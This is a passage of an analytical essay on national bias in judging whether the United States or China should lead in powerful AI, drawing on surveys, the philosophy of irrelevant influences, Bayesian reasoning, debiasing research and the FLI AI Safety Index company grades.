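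The difference matters especially for China. Its government can order almost any company in the country to withdraw a product, which could make it an effective regulator. Someone who fears unchecked power would see the same authority as a reason to keep that government from controlling the most powerful AI. Similarly, an American could think Congress is hopeless at writing technology laws but still prefer American control because courts and elections might limit the damage.

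Pew's question about American leadership comes closer to the dispute, but people could have called that leadership important because they wanted well-paid jobs for Americans, without believing it would make the rest of the world better off. None of these polls asked who should control AI that could overpower every government. A Pakistani who trusts China to regulate chatbots might want neither China nor the United States to have AI that powerful.

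## Who takes part in the debate about AI control

Few people who answer opinion polls write about who should control AI. Most published arguments come from a much smaller group of AI researchers, safety advocates, think-tank staff and officials. If most of them live in a few allied countries, agreement among them is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

### Where the participants live

Effective altruists and users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, have written much of the English-language argument over whether an American lead in AI would be better. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, reports that 34 percent of the effective altruists who responded lived in the United States, 13.5 percent in Britain and 32 percent elsewhere in Europe. Only about 7 percent lived in low- and middle-income countries, which have more than four fifths of the world's population.

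LessWrong's users are more American. In an unofficial 2024 survey of them, 135 of the 274 people who named their country, or 49 percent, chose the United States. About two thirds chose the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Three chose India and at most two chose China. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

Good counts of AI safety and governance organisations by country are hard to find. The list of writers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, gives a rough idea. It includes people from at least six British organisations, including Oxford and Apollo Research, from Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment in the United States, and from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing. Britain is probably overrepresented, because the British government's AI Security Institute runs the report's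 secretariat.

### Where the researchers come from

The people who do the technical research are a very different group. Several analysts have traced the careers of authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, using the country of an author's first degree as a rough guide to national origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give the figures for 2019 and 2022. The Economist repeated the analysis for 2025 with a sample of 600 papers.

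| Share of NeurIPS authors (%) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | nearly 50 | 50 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 37 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 32 |

NeurIPS may make China look stronger than it is. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many leading Americans work in secretive laboratories. The data company Digital Science finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the United States first, so the two are probably counting different people. On either count, researchers in China make up a far larger share of the AI field than of the English-language forums where people debate who should control AI.

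### Which governments take part

In 2024 an advisory body of the United Nations examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, more than half of the UN's members, belonged to none. Most of those 118 were in the global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

*The good, the not so good, and the ugly*, Brookings' response to a draft of the UN report, treats this as unremarkable. It argues that it makes sense for the seven countries, which are the members of the G7, to take the lead because AI has advanced the most there. That explains the United States' role well but the other six countries' roles poorly. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, but only one each from Britain, France and Canada. Neither China nor South Korea is in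 the G7. AI will also affect countries that don't build it.

The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, which produced a preliminary report for a 2026 summit in Geneva. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the panel found that AI governance was still fragmented, largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could give some of the 118 countries a seat. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, won't be convinced the organization is gaining traction until a broader range of countries joins.

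### How a group can go wrong when its members reason well

A group in this debate can reach a slanted conclusion even if every member weighs the evidence fairly. This can happen when members rely on the same news sources and so make the same mistakes. Many foreigners, for example, rely on the English newsletter of Concordia AI. The China Media Project says that groups like Concordia amplify Chinese promises, and that readers should check those promises against observable safety failures. If it is right, the newsletter's readers may all be too hopeful. A newsletter that chose only alarming statements would mislead its readers just as badly in the other direction.

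Chinese scholars who want effective altruists to answer them usually have to argue in English, and Chinese terms can mislead in translation. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Ding translates it as "Safety/Security" in the title of a Chinese report in *ChinAI #343*, a newsletter of translations. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that *kekong*, "controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An English speaker who reads that Beijing wants AI to be controllable might wrongly conclude that officials are worried about a machine takeover.

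Some people also keep quiet because speaking would be too risky. According to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. A Chinese scientist can safely criticise the AI race, but she would risk far more by arguing that the party should not control powerful AI, so outsiders can't take her silence on that question as agreement.

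Many Americans publicly criticize their government's AI policy, but Chinese-born researchers in the United States have more reason to be careful. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of high-profile indictments of such researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. A Chinese-born researcher who thought a Chinese lead in AI would be no worse than an American one might sensibly keep that opinion to herself.

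A divided group can look united when people who hold the unpopular view stay silent. For example, if 100 experts are split evenly but 40 of the 50 with the unpopular view say nothing, the public debate will have 50 people on one side and 10 on the other, which looks like 83 percent agreement.

### What a thousand opinions are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence remains when judges share their mistakes. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity and that each person's error has variance σ², a measure of how far off people typically are. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates then has an error variance of

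σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of people. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 3. The average opinion of the thousand is only as reliable as the average of three people whose errors are unrelated. Another thousand similar people would add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, the original thousand would be equivalent to about 10 people, and with 0.01, about 91.

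A small group with different sources can help much more. Suppose 50 people from elsewhere join. Their errors also have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, but none with the errors of the first thousand. The effective number rises from 3.3 to 6.5 if each group's average counts equally, but only to 3.7 if every person counts equally, because the thousand far outnumber the fifty.

The figure of 0.3 is an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation directly on the question of who would use superhuman AI best, because nobody knows the right answer. Agreement alone doesn't show that the correlation is high, since people who had all found the truth would also agree.

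### What Chinese writers say

Chinese specialists could be the smaller group in that example. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, Concordia AI collected some of their opinions in Wagner and Lindblad's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The article summarises four sets of views, none of which includes a call for China to win a race.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers the "AI race" story deeply problematic because it feeds mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives on safety. She thinks a sweeping deal with the United States is unrealistic, so she suggests starting with narrow shared problems, such as how to test models. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the agreement between the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers.

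Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that when China or the United States seeks safety in a technological lead, it may make both countries less secure. But she says China won't accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States alone defines. Many Americans would feel the same about rules written in Beijing. She also insists that AI governance can't become a closed club and must include the global South.

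The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, comes closer to claiming leadership. It argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world to effective AI governance. Someone from a third country, such as Kenya, might find this no more appealing than an American claim to lead alone.

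Chinese writers also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and has said that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. According to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape human control but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term.

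In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly warned about "loss of control" of AI, which Arcesati says was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She is not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. An essay in the party's top theory journal the day before had used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing pays more attention to model safety now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, though the motive may be strategic. Her account fits the earlier suggestion that Chinese concern about AI would grow as China caught up.

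Foreign readers should consider how these statements were selected and why they were made. Concordia chose which views to summarise, and the people it summarised were writing around the time of a summit, when a conciliatory tone was useful. Zeng's warnings appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which MIRI, an American group worried about superintelligence, compiled to show that China is willing to cooperate. Chinese and Western writers also share some sources. The Chinese think tank that wants joint leadership cites the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly, so its agreement with Western researchers on that point is not fully independent.

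### Who belongs to "we"

Writers who picture a mostly American audience can leave other readers out without noticing. On a forum for effective altruists, one writer worried that caution might mean "we" would not deploy an AI system when that was necessary, for example "to beat China". A Norwegian commenter replied, "Keep me out of your 'we'." The commenter had friends in China and asked the writer to name the actual fear, such as Xi Jinping becoming a "god-emperor".

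The commenter did not support the Chinese government, and strongly preferred that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk, rather than Xi, have the most influence over AGI. They objected to treating this preference as a contest between nations, which could turn dislike of a government into hatred of a people. Someone can avoid the same problem by blaming Vladimir Putin for invading Ukraine without calling Russia an evil country.

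Another participant argued that AI from the free world, including the European Union and Taiwan, would probably embody better values than AI from China. A Norwegian reader can accept or reject that argument, but a writer who says "we" assumes she already agrees. "We" is also a poor description of the forum's readers, since about two thirds of the effective altruists in the 2024 survey lived outside the United States.

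### Migrants and cosmopolitans

Many people in this debate don't live in the country they grew up in. Elsey and Moss found that 34 percent of respondents in Britain and 62 percent in Switzerland came from another country. In the United States the figure was 12 percent, no higher than in the general population. American AI research is much more mixed. Of the 2025 NeurIPS authors at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had a first degree from China and roughly 35 percent had one from the United States.

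A migrant may be biased towards either her old country or her new one. A researcher who left China because she disliked its government may judge it too harshly, while one who misses her family there, or has met with suspicion in America, may be too generous to it. Migrants who stay abroad are also a selected group. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 were still at one in 2025 and ten had moved to Chinese institutions. The 87 probably think better of the United States, on average, than the ten.

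Cosmopolitans, who try to care equally about people everywhere, can overcorrect for nationalist bias. An American afraid of sounding nationalistic may reject a good argument for an American lead because crude patriots also use it. LessWrong users may also lean against an American lead because of their age and politics. Their median age in the 2024 survey was 31, and only 5 percent called themselves conservative. In Pew's 2026 poll, young people and Democrats cared least about American leadership. A forum can therefore be biased against American claims even if half its users are American.

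Migrants also poorly represent people who never left. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven foundational papers and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Americans who know Chinese AI researchers only as colleagues in California are unlikely to have met those researchers.

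## How much confidence a suspected bias should cost

An American who favours an American lead in AI may be told that she would think the opposite if she had been born in Shanghai. That may well be true. Philosophers call a cause like her birthplace an *irrelevant influence*, because it can shape her belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. But her critic might favour an American lead if he had grown up in Ohio, and much of what people rightly believe also depends on where they grew up. Philosophers disagree about how much confidence she should lose.

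### Beliefs that come from upbringing

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up among communists in Montreal and remained a committed egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000) he asks how people can keep such beliefs once they know where they got them. He imagines identical twin sisters raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither hears a new argument, but each realises that she would almost certainly have her sister's religion if they had swapped homes. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to go on believing.

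His argument has three premises:

1. It isn't rational to believe something rather than a rival view if you know you have no good reason to.
2. You have no good reason if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
3. Many people who believe what they grew up with can see that their grounds are no better than those of people who grew up with something else.

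It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen found this hard to accept and wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he couldn't easily say what was wrong with it.

Cohen had the same problem with a belief he acquired as an adult. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish sentences that are true only because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly rejected this distinction. Cohen had studied the arguments against it carefully and decided they were bad, but he suspected that he would have found them good if he had gone to Harvard. An analyst who has spent ten years in Washington think tanks or at a Beijing university should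 have a similar suspicion.

The American might answer that she knows sophisticated arguments for an American lead and has met only crude ones for a Chinese lead. Cohen rejected this type of reply because the American has no reason to think that someone in Beijing knows only crude arguments for a Chinese lead. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post about his example, adds that people should immediately doubt their belief if they think both sides' reasons are equally weighty and each side merely knows its own better.

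Cohen makes an exception for beliefs with overwhelming grounds. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round needn't worry that flat-earthers would have taught him otherwise. A similar exception covers the American's belief that American companies released more notable AI models than Chinese ones in 2025, since anyone can count them, but not her forecast that her government would use superhuman AI better.

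### Whether the influence matters by itself

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. Roger White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with an example. He believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. Growing up in the United States may similarly have shown the American how courts and newspapers restrain a president. To that extent, her birthplace influenced her by giving her evidence. But someone from Shanghai has evidence she lacks, such as years of dealing with Chinese officials.

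White thinks irrelevant influences are worrying only because they point to disagreement. If he is right, the American learns nothing new from the remark about Shanghai, provided she already knew that many intelligent and well-informed Chinese people disagree with her. Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that a shared bias can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, their agreement would not make their beliefs any more trustworthy.

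The main dispute is whether learning of an irrelevant influence should by itself lower a person's confidence. Vavova thinks it should only if the person has good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video and read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. The data seem overwhelming, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers email to say that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to interpret the data that way, and that they can't tell you which half you were in.

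You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work and that you were lucky to be in the other half, because that reply relies on the judgment now in doubt. The researcher who sent the email might also have been primed at some point, but she has no particular reason to think so, so she can go on trusting her own reading of the data.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could consider their upbringing lucky. Vavova answers that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnotist's actions are no evidence about Maine's capital.

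Vavova also rejects a stricter rule that people should lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White had warned that this rule leads to doubt about nearly everything, since people can't check all of their own thinking without relying on it. Vavova's own rule applies only when there is evidence of an ordinary mistake.

By that rule, the mere possibility that she would think differently in Shanghai gives the American no reason to be less confident. But she does have independent evidence of error. The experiments described earlier suggest that people favour their compatriots and give their own country too much credit, and those findings don't depend on whether her government would use AI well. She is therefore more like the person who bought the puppy than like the researcher, although she doesn't know how strongly loyalty has influenced her. Vavova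 accepts that people often can't know this and asks them to correct their beliefs only as far as they can.

The American may think that a Chinese official's upbringing distorted his views more than her own upbringing distorted hers. Vavova allows for this. If Harvard's professors had been charismatic and Oxford's dull, Cohen could have kept his belief because he suspected that Harvard students were more likely to have followed their teachers. China's censorship could similarly give the American reason to suspect the official's views more than her own, since it keeps many people from hearing the case against the party. But censorship is also one of her reasons for opposing a Chinese lead, and Vavova's test requires her to set those reasons aside. At most, the censorship shows that the official's confidence is a poor guide to whether he is right, and the same could be true of hers.

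### What a feeling of confidence is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows how little a feeling can be worth. Imagine that the American would feel confident in her own side with probability 0.95 if an American lead really would be better, and with probability 0.80 if it would not. If she starts out at 50 percent and then takes her feeling as evidence, the probability that an American lead would be better is

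(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

She may feel nearly certain, but that feeling justifies a belief of only 54 percent, because she would probably have had it either way. A loyal person's doubts about her own side are better evidence than her confidence in it. The probability that she would lack confidence is 0.05 if her belief is true and 0.20 if it is false, so lacking confidence should lower her belief from 50 to 20 percent.

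Evidence that doesn't depend on the feeling can change the result considerably. She might choose a test before seeing any results and ask someone with no stake in the answer to carry it out. If the outcome is three times as likely if an American lead would be better than if it wouldn't, her confidence should rise from 54 percent to 78. But if her confidence led her to keep searching until she found a favourable report, she would have found one whether or not an American lead would be better, so she should stay at 54 percent.

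How much a suspected bias should lower her confidence therefore depends on what supported her belief. The table shows how confident she should be afterward if she started at 90 percent.

| What supports her belief | Justified confidence (%) | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Her feeling alone | 54 | 36 |
| Her feeling and one independent result | 78 | 12 |
| Her feeling and two independent results | 91 | None |

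Each result is again three times as likely if an American lead would be better, and the two results must come from different sources. Someone who learns she is biased shouldn't discard results like these, because her bias didn't produce them.

The result depends heavily on the 0.80 figure. If she would feel confident only 30 percent of the time when an American lead was not better, the feeling alone would justify a probability of 76 percent. If she would feel confident 95 percent of the time in either case, the feeling would give her no evidence and she should stay at 50 percent. She therefore needs to know how often she would feel confident if she were wrong, and people are bad at judging this about themselves.

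### Seeing bias in other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how much various biases affected them and others. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their seminar classmates, and fellow airport travellers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective after reading how a bias could have affected those ratings. In the last study, participants recognised that a peer was explaining a test result in a self-serving way, but thought their own similar explanations were unbiased.

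One cause is that people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. An analyst who remembers making a special effort to be fair to China may take the effort as proof that she succeeded. People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so they suspect bias when well-informed people disagree with them. Pronin (2007) warns that this matters for conflicts between groups. If American and Chinese negotiators each think that only the other side is biased, both will see little point in listening.

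In a 2005 study by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it to self-interest more than supporters did. The opponents may have been right, but it would be a mistake to treat their disagreement with him as evidence of his motives.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) compared three explanations for the blind spot and found most support for the idea that it comes largely from how participants understand the questions. Someone asked to compare herself with the average person, for example, may assume that the researcher expects a difference. If so, the blind spot is weaker evidence that people lack self-knowledge, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to trust her own feeling of fairness.

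Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, applies this research to the common practice of dismissing opponents as biased. In the worst version, people infer the bias from their own conclusion. An American reasons that an American lead would be better, that a Chinese expert who denies this is therefore wrong, and that since the expert is clever and well informed, he must be biased. Anyone can dismiss any opponent this way, even one who knows far more.

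Calling an opponent biased is more reasonable when the evidence against their view is overwhelming, as it is against the Flat Earth Society's. Few questions about who should control AI have such one-sided evidence. It is also reasonable to point out something that usually distorts judgment. If a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played best, and you learn that he is Aksel's father, you can give his opinion less weight. But it is also worth checking for anything that might counteract the bias. Aksel's father could be a professional contest judge who has trained himself to be fair to his own students. Likewise, a Chinese expert may have spent years testing his views on foreign colleagues.

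National loyalty usually distorts judgment, but the American who dismisses the Chinese expert on that ground can be dismissed for the same reason. To trust her own judgment over his, she needs a reason to think she is less biased. Ballantyne compares people in her position to a pilot above 10,000 feet who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs the pilot's reasoning but leaves it feeling normal, so rechecking a fuel calculation won't help. The pilot needs an oxygen detector or some other check that the altitude can't affect. Carefully rechecking one's reasoning is similarly a poor test of whether loyalty has affected a judgment about AI, particularly if Keller is right that patriots have a motive not to notice its effect.

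Trying to consider the other side can also fail. Ballantyne cites psychologists who found that people who tried harder to think of reasons against their first judgment sometimes became more convinced that it was right. He concludes that people can dismiss their opponents as biased less often than they would like, and should hold many controversial beliefs less confidently.

### Overcorrection

People who take this advice can go too far. Vavova points out that a correction may have to go up or down, depending on which way the influence pushed. A person might be a firm atheist only because her parents were so religious. Similarly, a Chinese student who hated his compulsory patriotic lessons may judge Beijing too harshly, and an American whose parents protested against every war may distrust Washington out of habit.

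Reflexive distrust of one's own country is as weak as evidence as reflexive confidence in it. If an American would doubt her own side with probability 0.95 when an American lead would not be better, and with probability 0.80 when it would, her doubt should lower a 50 percent belief that it would be better only to about 46 percent. Other people may give her doubt too much weight because criticising one's own country looks brave and fair-minded, though it is less brave in a university department or online forum where nearly everyone does it.

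Automatically discounting a judgment for suspected bias can also increase an error. In the GovAI survey described earlier, more Americans gave a high rating to Chinese AI research than to American research, although the United States was probably ahead. Someone who assumed that Americans always overrate their own country would have lowered the rating of American research still further.

An engineer at a frontier laboratory can make the same mistake. Embarrassed by how convenient it is to think her employer careful, she may start treating its safety tests as public relations while accepting a competitor's tests at face value. She no longer favours her employer, but she still isn't comparing the tests. People can also overestimate bias in others. Ballantyne cites experiments in which participants expected other people to be more self-serving than they turned out to be. An outsider who ignores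 everything Americans and Chinese people say about their own governments would therefore lose information.

Often the American won't know whether to move her estimate up or down. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Seyed Mohammad Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the worry is a reason to do something that could settle the matter. For the American, this might mean looking for new evidence instead of debating whether to lower her estimate from 70 percent to 60.

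### When the long-run effect becomes unknowable

Correctly discounting a judgment for bias may still leave the long-run question unanswered. *Cluelessness*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016), starts from an old worry that we may never be able to tell which of two actions would turn out better, because most effects of any action are unpredictable and many lie far in the future.

Greaves thinks this worry is often harmless. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly changes when other people get home, and so eventually which children they conceive. One of those children could become a tyrant, but so could a child conceived if he hadn't stopped. He has no reason to think either is more likely, so he can ignore the possibility. Which country leads in AI would also affect who meets whom and who is born, but nobody has reason to expect these accidents to favour either country.

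The problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect lasting effects, but the reasons point in different directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. Philosophers call this *complex cluelessness*, and the question of who should control AI seems to be an example. A freer society may be better at correcting its moral mistakes, but hurrying to put it ahead might cause everyone to lose control of AI. There is no record of similar cases to show how much each consideration should count.

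We can express this uncertainty with a range of estimates instead of a single number. The invented figures below show, in percentage points, how much a country's better institutions raise the probability of a good long-run future and how much hurrying to put that country ahead lowers it. The worst net effect combines the smallest increase with the largest decrease, and the best does the reverse.

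| Situation | Benefit of institutions | Cost of hurrying | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little hurrying | 5 to 20 | 1 to 4 | +1 to +19 |
| Little hurrying, with the benefit discounted for bias | 0 to 15 | 1 to 4 | −4 to +14 |
| Much hurrying | 5 to 20 | 3 to 15 | −10 to +17 |

With little hurrying, every combination favours that country, so a preference for it still holds even though nobody knows how large the benefit is. With much hurrying, reasonable estimates differ on whether its lead would do good or harm. In the middle row, if most of the people who estimated the benefit were citizens of that country, a modest discount of 5 points for bias is enough to create the same uncertainty.

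Someone who has to make a decision might use the middle of each range, which would favour the country in all three rows. This is sensible if the ranges come from measurements, but if they are guesses, so is the middle. Raising the largest deduction in the last row from 15 to 25 points would make the midpoint slightly negative, and nobody has good enough evidence to say which figure is right.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two types of uncertainty fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, the accidents that Greaves thinks the driver can ignore may not be safe to ignore. This would be a problem for nearly every decision with lasting effects, including whether to build a hospital, so it would not be a special objection to preferring one country's lead.

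A moderate preference is most likely to survive a suspicion of bias when acting on it requires little haste or conflict. An American might want her country to keep its current lead in AI, but not want it to cut safety testing to double that lead. A preference is also easier to defend if it concerns the next few decades, because the current state of courts, elections and safety rules is better evidence about that period than about the next thousand years. She can therefore reasonably prefer an American lead for her own lifetime and her children's while admitting that she doesn't know whether it would be better in the long run. That uncertainty gives a Chinese citizen no stronger reason to think that a Chinese lead would be better.

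## Which evidence could correct the judgment

Someone who suspects that loyalty has shaped her view of who should lead in AI can lower her confidence, but she can also look for evidence that would have come out the same way whatever she wanted. No single method guarantees such evidence, because each guards against only some biases.

### What each method removes and what it leaves

| Method | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves |
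|---|---|---|
| Fixing the criteria before naming the actors | Picking the measure on which one's own side does best | The values behind the criteria |
| Showing the same act under different labels | Reacting to the actor's name | Mistakes that affect every rating equally |
| Asking third-party judges | Loyalty to a contender | Alliances, and ignorance of one or both sides |
| Asking migrants who know both sides | Ignorance | Their reasons for moving |
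| Testimony against the speaker's interest | Self-serving bias | Grudges and new interests |
| Forecasts with a deadline | Vague claims and later excuses | Errors about anything after the deadline |
| Adversarial collaboration | Each side choosing the test that suits it | Assumptions that both sides share |

If an American comparing the United States and China has to write down her measures and their weights before looking up the data, she can't drop imprisonment rates when they turn out to favour China. But the values behind her list can still decide the result, so two people with opposite loyalties could each write half of the list.

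Migrants' reasons for moving matter less when people who moved in opposite directions agree. Suppose that researchers who left China for the United States and researchers who left the United States for China both report that Chinese laboratories hide more accidents. Resentment of the country they left can't explain both answers. An admission is also most informative when the speaker risks something by making it and gains nothing. Praise for American incident reporting would be stronger evidence from a serving Chinese official than from a Chinese emigrant looking for work in Washington.

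In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents agree in advance on a test and on what each result would mean. An American and a Chinese analyst might agree to give credit for openness to whichever government first publishes a full account of a serious AI accident. Neither could later dismiss the test as the other side's idea. But if both wrongly assume that governments will control the most powerful AI, their collaboration won't reveal the mistake.

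### How well people can correct themselves

The easiest remedy is to imagine the opposite case. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments in which they told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and led others to consider the opposite. In the experiment on social issues, the second group did this by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study just as highly if its results had favoured the other side. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. An analyst who reads that a Chinese laboratory has delayed a model can likewise ask what she would have concluded if the laboratory were American.

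Later trials suggest that the method helps, though not reliably. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, a review of 87 studies, counted 60 interventions as at least partly successful, but journals publish successes more readily than failures. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered people's stated chance of using a supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 percent (0.31 standard deviations) when they had seen a high initial score, but it hardly changed their ratings of the supplier's service. Even the clearest of these effects would narrowly miss statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

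Considering an alternative may also improve judgments only by making them less extreme. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who do this may split the difference or move to the middle because they feel less sure. That helps someone whose first judgment was too extreme, but it would make someone less accurate if she had correctly judged that one government would be far more careful than the other.

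*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports that open-minded people are less prone to most biases but favour their own side of an argument about as much as other people do. An expert's reputation for open-mindedness is therefore a weak reason to trust her on a question that involves her own country.

Paying people for accuracy has worked better, at least on questions with known answers. In four experiments that Steve Rathje and colleagues published in 2023, 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Payment for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Part of the original gap apparently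 came from people giving answers that favored their party rather than answers they believed, and people may do the same when they tell pollsters that their own country is best. Nobody can pay people for being right about who would use superhuman AI better, but a government could reward its analysts for accurately forecasting a rival's next safety law.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent, and neither moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. They weren't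 defending rival countries, so a similar exercise between Americans and Chinese might go better or worse. But even cooperative opponents may find that most of their disagreement is about things they can't check soon.

### One set of criteria for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades American, Chinese and European companies by the same criteria. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. They also sent the nine companies a survey. Five answered, including only one Chinese company, Z.ai.

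Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averaged those results to get an overall score, on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | B− |
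| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D− |

The American companies, counting Google DeepMind, average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, so nationality is a poor guide to any particular company's score. Mistral came last although the EU has some of the strictest AI laws, which counts against treating Europe's rules as evidence that its companies are careful.

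The gap between the two countries also depends heavily on the type of evidence. The grades for current harms are based partly on standard tests of how models behave. Converted to numbers, they average about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones. For information sharing, the averages are 2.2 and 0.9. Chinese companies may be doing much less about safety than American ones, or they may be doing more than they publish. The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, so it gave the experts an explanation of Chinese regulation, under which companies often answer to officials instead of publishing voluntary policies. Outsiders still have good reason to trust a company less when they can't see what it does.

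Six of the seven experts work in the United States, Canada or Britain, and the seventh, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing. All of them knew which company they were grading and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so loyalty could have influenced their grades even though they used the same criteria. Readers can't check whether it did, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Publishing averages by the experts' country would reveal Zeng's grades, but with three or four Chinese members on the panel, the institute could publish a Chinese average without revealing any one member's grades.

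The criteria also reflect the institute's own values. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Someone who thinks such a ban unwise would not count that endorsement as good conduct. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The scores also describe companies, so they can't show how either government would use the AI those companies build.

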